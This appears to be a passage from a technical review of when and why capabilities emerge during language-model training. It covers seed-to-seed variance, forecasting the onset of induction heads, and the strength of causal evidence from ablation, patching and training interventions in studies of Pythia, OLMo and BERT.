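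Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models start by favouring the same wrong answer, not because they share knowledge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in next-token predictions, which converged sharply across seeds, diverged sharply, and then, only in larger models, slowly converged again.

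Two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, and both were flagged for final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. But seed 4 seems more unusual than seed 3. The paper lists a value for each seed, which it calls a regression coefficient but which looks like a fitted accuracy score. By that measure, seed 4 was about 2.8 standard deviations below average and seed 3 only about 0.6.

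Van der Wal and colleagues also sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, using statistics of the weights. The first change of state came at step 2,000 in every 160-million-parameter run. At 410 million parameters, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even with the two outliers excluded. Their conclusion that training is "largely stable" therefore fits the smaller models better than the largest one.

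*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that larger models vary less between training runs. Benchmark accuracy varied widely across seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights.

### Runs that split into two groups

An average and a standard deviation can also hide the most important difference between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low, so few runs scored near the average.

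To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the split, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. The two clusters were still there with this continuous score.

The same thing happened with a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions by randomising its last attention layer and its readout, then trained them on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near 0% and the other 25% or more (guessing gives 25%). The loss on the questions also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

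These 80 versions aren't 80 independent training runs, because they all started from the same pretrained weights in all the other layers. The two clusters also mostly separate models that learned to answer in the required format from models that didn't, so they provide little evidence about when a model acquires the knowledge.

The grammar experiment is better evidence about training recipes, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models from scratch. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. The researchers used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. In one setting with 80 seeds, some runs scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show when the successful runs changed, or whether the others would have changed later.

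A recipe like this needs two numbers, the share of runs that gain the ability and the range of dates among those that do.

### Predicting the date in each run

If a capability emerges at different steps in runs with different seeds, something earlier in each run might predict when it will emerge. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreplicated single-author preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, tests this on two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted induction as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at two tests in a row. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

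In every run, an attention head that attends to the previous token formed before induction appeared. The step at which this head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs developed induction (rank correlation 0.977), with a median of 975 steps' notice. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of a forecast interval, about 300 steps, and all of the other 15 fell inside their intervals. The lower bound on coverage for 15 out of 15 is 82%, so the result is compatible with the intended 90% but doesn't establish it. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecasts were also right for 10 of 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its text, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

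The 975-step gap between the head and induction did not hold for every training recipe. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In both cases, a forecast that induction would appear 975 steps after the head would have been more than 1,200 steps too early.

Howe then noticed that, across 80 runs with various settings, the warning signal came about 84% of the way to the step at which induction appeared. In a new test at another learning rate, induction appeared in all five runs within the predicted range, between 1.11 and 1.36 times the signal's step number. This rule covers more training setups but is much less precise. For a signal at step 5,500, the range is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps separating the earliest and latest of the original 30 runs.

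### False alarms in blocked runs

A signal that appears in every run will be present whenever an ability develops, so a forecast also needs testing on runs where the ability can't develop. Howe blocked induction by removing all repetition from the training text. In ten such runs on the original language, the previous-token head never formed, so there were no false alarms.

However, that language gave the model no other use for the head. Howe designed a second language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. With this language, the head formed in all ten blocked runs, so every run produced a false alarm.

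Combining the head with a second signal, a small early improvement in the model's predictions when text repeats, removed all ten false alarms. In the ten runs that did learn induction, the combined signal still appeared a median of 1,900 steps in advance. Howe calls the combination "certified", but zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Pooling all 33 blocked runs in the preprint would lower that limit to about 9%, although those runs used different training recipes.

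The failure shows the risk of generalising from a precursor. The head appeared before induction in all 30 ordinary runs, and running more seeds on that language, however many, would not have revealed that the head could form without induction.

### Why five Pythia models can count as one

Howe's preprint also contains the five Pythia series that all seemed to acquire induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. The models share a batch size and a context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence), and both affect when induction appears, so the five series are not independent confirmations of that figure.

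Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured this effect. They fitted a formula to 35 models, most of which they had trained themselves:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length. The result is the step at which the best induction head's score starts to rise. Repeating six of the configurations with three seeds each gave similar dates within each configuration.

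Model size made no significant difference to when the change happened. But the estimate is uncertain enough that a model ten times larger could change anywhere from about a quarter earlier to a third later, so this result doesn't rule out the modest advantage for larger models that other studies report.

If shared settings largely determine when the change happens, results from five models with those settings are evidence about only one training setup. They are useful evidence that model size has little effect on the timing within that setup, but they can't show that models trained with other settings would change at 2.1 billion tokens.

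Pythia's wide checkpoint spacing adds to the appearance of agreement. The latest emergence date in Howe's 30 runs was 1.31 times the earliest, a spread that would fit easily between Pythia's consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four Pythia sizes, with nine seeds at each size. The heads appeared around step 1,000 in every run, although their layer varied. Curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but any curves that stay low and then rise between the same two checkpoints will be strongly correlated.

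Aoyama and colleagues' formula also becomes less reliable outside the models they trained. For Pythia's settings it gives about 400 steps, but at step 512 the best head in Howe's measurements still showed almost no induction. For the first OLMo series, which used about 4 million tokens per step, it gives just over 1 billion tokens, but Howe found that OLMo passed the induction threshold between 8 and 12 billion. The two studies' different measures may explain some of this gap, but probably not a factor of six.

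### Steps, tokens and loss

Whether two runs changed "at the same point" depends on how the researcher measures progress. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the batch size multiplies the number of steps before induction by 0.77 and the number of tokens by 1.55. Suppose one run uses a million tokens per step and changes at step 1,000, after 1 billion tokens. A run with twice the batch size would change earlier in steps, at about step 770, but later in tokens, after about 1.55 billion.

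Both statements are correct. A developer deciding which checkpoint to test needs the training step, while someone asking how much text the ability requires needs the number of tokens.

A third way to line up the runs is by loss. If two models gain an ability at the same loss, they predicted text about equally well overall at that point, even if one took far longer to get there. The losses are comparable only if the test text is the same and is split into tokens the same way, because loss per token depends on how much text each token covers.

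Runs with similar training loss can also differ on a specific task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training loss across 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, while loss on MMLU questions split into more than one. Emergence at an earlier training step doesn't mean that the model is better. Aoyama and colleagues trained on a fixed 1 billion tokens and found that induction emerged at earlier steps with larger batches, though the effect levelled off beyond 128 sequences. The final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 sequences and then got worse.

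### Claims about language models in general

Few studies vary enough conditions to support a claim about language models in general. The broadest, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 checkpoints, models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two collections of training text. It also compares transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For that comparison, Michaelov and colleagues trained each architecture with six random seeds on the same text in the same order.

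In every model, predictions first matched the frequencies of single words most closely, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. This is strong evidence that the order is the same across models, but it doesn't establish that each stage occurs at the same point in training. The order may follow from the task, since it takes much less text to estimate how common a word is than how common a five-word sequence is. There is less reason to expect every model to learn, say, arithmetic and translation in the same order.

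Howe's results for public models also support the claim that models can develop these mechanisms in the same order but at different points in training. The previous-token head came before induction in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, but Pythia acquired induction by 2.1 billion tokens, while the first OLMo series acquired it only after 8 billion.

The arithmetic for 3 of 3 runs doesn't apply to 3 of 3 architectures. Researchers can draw new seeds for a recipe at random, but they don't draw architectures or training texts at random from all possible ones. As Trott points out, the models available for study reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample. Researchers who make a general claim should therefore list what it covers. For Michaelov and colleagues, that is three architectures trained to predict the next word of mostly English text, with at most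 12 billion parameters.

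## From coincidence in time to cause

Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of learning in every model they tested, but a consistent order doesn't show that one step causes the next. Many papers on emergence go further and claim that a capability appeared because a structure formed inside the model, usually a few attention heads with a particular function.

Suppose the researcher finds an attention head that moves the carry from one column of a sum to the next. It forms between steps 36,000 and 37,000, just as accuracy passes 50%. The head may be why the model gets the sums right. But another change, such as the model learning to keep tens and units apart, could have caused both. The ability could also have appeared a few hundred steps before the head.

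The match in timing could also be luck. Say a model has 384 heads, and each changes sharply once, in a random one of the 143 gaps between checkpoints. An average of 2.7 heads will then change in any given gap, and the chance that at least one does is 93%, so a researcher who searches all the heads for one that changed at the right time will probably find one. Repeating the study with new seeds guards against luck, but not against a common cause, which would make both curves rise together in every run.

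### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Result that supports a causal claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier timing | The structure forms before the ability in every run | Something else drives both |
| Ablation at the checkpoint | Disabling the structure removes the ability, and disabling random components doesn't | The model may have come to depend on the structure only after gaining the ability |
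| Patching between checkpoints | Copying the structure into an earlier checkpoint brings the ability with it | The structure may be only the last of several changes that the ability needed |
| Changing training | The ability comes earlier, later or never, depending on when the structure forms | The change to training may affect the ability directly |

Timing is stronger evidence against a causal claim than for one. If an ability appears before a structure, the structure can't have caused the ability's first appearance, but the order is unsettled when the intervals for the two dates overlap. A structure that normally appears first may still not be enough to produce the ability. In Howe's blocked runs, for example, the previous-token head formed but induction never followed.

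Ablation shows what a checkpoint depends on now, which may differ from what gave it the ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare the problem to the human tailbone, because a structure that formed early and no longer matters may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. Ablation is still the most direct test of what a particular checkpoint uses, but it ranks low here because the claim is about how the checkpoint acquired the ability.

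Researchers can directly test whether a structure causes a capability by changing training to alter that structure, but they need a comparison. A penalty or a new architecture can make a model worse for many reasons, so they should also train a model with an equally large change that leaves the structure alone.

### Six arguments about induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known causal claim of this kind. It studied 34 transformers, with one training run each, and proposed that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in models of any size. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

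"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes six arguments and grades how well each supports two claims, that induction heads do some of the in-context learning and that they do most of it. Each cell below gives the grade for "some" first, then the grade for "most". A dash means the paper gives no grade. The small models have up to six layers, and the attention-only ones lack the MLP layers that normally process each token between attention layers.

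| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both appear in the same window of training | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – / – |
| 4. The same heads do more abstract tasks | – / – | – / – | Plausibility / plausibility |
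| 5. The heads' mechanism explains the effect | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
| 6. Small and large models look alike | – / – | – / – | Analogy / analogy |
| Overall | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning. No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the window. But Olsson and colleagues point out that the large models had only about 15 checkpoints, which makes a coincidence less surprising. They also suggest a common cause. During the window, a model may learn to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once.

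**Changing the architecture.** An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. To find the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, an induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token. Normally a head in an earlier layer supplies it, so a one-layer model can't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys to

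k′ⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

where kⱼ is the key at position j and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before.

The one-layer result partly answers the common-cause objection. A one-layer model has no second layer of heads to combine with the first, so learning to combine them can't explain its improvement. But smeared keys also give information about the preceding token to heads that do something other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, and warn that large models may have other mechanisms.

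Ablating (removing) induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In attention-only models, almost all of it seemed to come from these heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Results from models with MLP layers are harder to interpret, because removing a head also disrupts whatever the MLPs do with its output. If two heads do the same job, removing one may have little effect. The researchers did not ablate heads in their full-scale models.

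"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades ablation as stronger evidence than the change of architecture, the reverse of the ranking above, because it is mainly about which heads are responsible for in-context learning in a trained model. The change of architecture, smeared keys, is better evidence for why in-context learning rose when it did, because it changed when the rise happened.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found induction heads that also handled more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with 25% for an even spread over four equally common types. These are selected examples,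 so they show what induction heads can do but not how much of the model's in-context learning these heads account for.

The researchers had used the weights of a small attention-only model to work out how its induction heads find and copy a token. A head that works this way must help the model predict repeated text. This supports the claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning, but is little evidence that they account for most of it.

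The large models resembled the small ones in going through the same window, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after it. Olsson and colleagues ask how the mechanism could differ if none of their measurements show a difference. They also give the best answer, which is that larger models have more heads and so more room for other combinations of heads to form in the same window.

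The evidence is therefore causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Olsson and colleagues add that it is weaker for the end of training than for the window. The in-context learning score stays level after the window, but predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so maintaining the same gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens may require new mechanisms.

### Suppressing an attention structure in BERT

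Chen and colleagues changed training much more selectively. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and during training some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this structure by how often the attention of the best heads picked out the word that another word grammatically depends on. In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Performance on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, improved sharply soon afterwards.

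They dated each change by the point where its curve accelerated most. The order of the dates was only the weakest kind of evidence, so they trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

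| Training | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty stayed on, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability showed a clear onset, and BLiMP accuracy ended seven points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities, but the table supports a weaker claim. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised models kept 17 of the 24 points that ordinary training adds. The structure seems necessary for the sudden improvement and for the last part of the ability, but most of the ability developed without it. Chen and colleagues also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it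 lost.

The penalty could also have lowered BLiMP accuracy by making the model worse overall. The rewarded models are evidence against this, because their loss was much higher than the penalized models' and their BLiMP accuracy didn't fall. But the comparison is imperfect, since the reward pushed them towards syntax. A penalty on attention between unrelated words at similar distances would be a closer comparison.

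The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared groups of three seeds each and report the seven-point difference as significant on a one-sided test, but by their rounded figures it is only about 1.9 standard errors.

Rewarding the structure left BLiMP accuracy at 0.74, and in ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the structure didn't correlate with the models' capabilities. These results are consistent with a threshold effect, in which a model needs some of the structure but gains nothing from more.

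The timing of the intervention also mattered. When the researchers lifted the penalty at step 3,000, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual. Around step 6,000, the penalised models developed another way of predicting words. If the penalty stayed on well past that point, the abrupt rise in the structure never happened. Lifting the penalty during the shift to this other method produced the worst models. An experiment with a single delay would therefore miss that short and long delays can have opposite effects.

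### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Patching one checkpoint with values from another requires no retraining, so Baherwani and colleagues could use the public Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes. They used four tasks: copying a string of numbers, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something.

The ten runs of a given size use different seeds but follow the same learning-rate schedule, and the point in training at which an ability appears varies widely among them. The schedule alone therefore can't explain when the ability appears, and the explanation must include something that varies from run to run.

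When they patched the first successful checkpoint's attention into the one before it, they changed only part of each head's output. That output is

SV

where S says how much attention each token pays to each earlier token and V holds the information available at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and replaced S in the earlier one with the later checkpoint's pattern, leaving the rest of the earlier model as it was. They did this for one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right answer, and then patched up to 16 of the top heads together.

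In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 between two checkpoints. A blog post about the study, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), reports that patching two heads recovered most of the jump. One head attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

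Patching is an intervention, so the post is not quite right to call the Pythia findings "purely observational". Patching shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task once its heads attended to the right positions. But it changes a finished checkpoint, not the training process, so it does not fully support the post's conclusion that learning these patterns causes the capability to emerge. An attention pattern also depends on everything the model computes in earlier layers, so the new pattern may be the last result of a long series of changes.

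The researchers did change training on two artificial tasks. In one, each output bit was the parity of a few input bits, as in the sparse parity task of Barak and colleagues. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the relevant positions, it learned the task in under 1,000. Knowing which bits to use is most of the solution, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

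The cellular automata task is more informative. Each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours, under one of 256 rules, so a model that attends to the right cells still has to learn the rules. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps without help finding the right attention pattern, and began to learn almost at once with it. This is good evidence that having to find the pattern delayed learning on this task. It is still unknown whether this also delays more complicated abilities in language models, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge.

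### What a single prompt can show

The main Pythia experiments test each capability with one prompt, and a model could answer some of these prompts correctly without the capability being tested. The copying prompt ends in 8 and the answer is 9, so a model that continues by counting would also get it right. The answer to the repetition prompt is "tion" after "atten", which a model could supply because it knows the word "attention". In the task about two people, a model that prefers one of the names has an even chance of being right.

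The patching results make the counting explanation unlikely for copying, because the patched heads attend to the positions that copying requires. The explanation is harder to rule out for the repetition task. Baherwani and colleagues found that repetition emerged early even in small models, as one would also expect of a common word.

The date also depends on the prompt. The paper's main text mentions "slight variations" between prompts, but its appendix says these variations make it hard to identify the relevant heads or measure trends across model sizes. All ten 410-million-parameter models passed the main copying prompt. A later comparison includes only the models that copied correctly on every prompt tried, and it lists seven. The other three therefore count as able to copy under the single-prompt definition, even though each failed on at least one other prompt.

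The researchers also used that comparison to test whether different prompts depend on the same heads. For each prompt, they took the 16 heads whose patterns helped most. For each pair of prompts, they then divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.229, compared with 0.048 for randomly chosen heads. Different prompts clearly depend on some of the same heads, but 0.229 means that only about 6 of the 16 were shared. The number was 10 in one model and 2 in another.

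Choosing heads by their effect on the test prompt can also make a patch look powerful when the effects are only random. Suppose that patching any one of 200 heads changed the result by a random amount that averages zero. The 16 heads with the largest gains would still show an average gain of about 1.9 standard deviations. If the effects simply added up, patching all 16 would produce a gain of about 30 standard deviations, while patching 16 randomly chosen heads would typically change the result by less than 4.

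Selection alone can't easily explain a jump from almost zero to most of 0.6 with only two heads, both with patterns that make sense for the task. But it probably still inflates the share of performance that the patch recovers. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing the patch on another, and by patching the same number of random heads as a control.

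### The heads at the onset and the heads at the end

Even a sound causal result at the onset may not hold later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the heads that first passed its induction test with those that passed at the end of training. The two groups shared 33% of their combined heads in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 29% in OLMoE.

The overlap can be as low as a third even when half of the early heads remain. If there were four heads at first and four at the end, with two in common, the overlap would be 2 shared heads out of 6 distinct heads, or 0.33. In OLMo, all the early heads remained, and the overlap is low because others joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, some strong early heads lost the induction pattern. In one OLMoE head, attention fell from 156 times the baseline to the baseline level.

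To see which heads mattered at different points in training, the study removed groups of them and measured the change in accuracy on induction with random tokens. The figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Heads removed | At the onset | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Early heads that later lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | Early heads that later lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
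| OLMoE | Heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

In Pythia, the early heads that lost the pattern had become attention sinks, and removing them at the end of training did no harm. A researcher who ablated only the finished model would have missed heads that were important at the onset. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had instead switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. This is also useful for induction, and removing one of them still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Removing another head, which had never passed the induction test, lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Some of the apparent turnover therefore occurs because the test detects only one of the functions that heads perform in the circuit.

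Accuracy on this test fell as the heads changed, which doesn't fit the study's conclusion that the induction capability is stable while the heads behind it change. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper by the same author (not the Xun of the steering tests), gives the finished models' accuracy as 4.05% for Pythia 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE. Those figures are far better than guessing among thousands of tokens. But at the onset, removing heads lowered each model's accuracy by more than 10 points, so it must have been above 10%, more than twice the final figure.

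The heads that drop out would probably be different with another seed. Xu shows this in a smaller model, with 51 million parameters, trained six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Each run learned the task with different heads. In one run, removing four heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. A causal claim about the recipe therefore has to describe what the heads do, because their positions in the network change from run to run.
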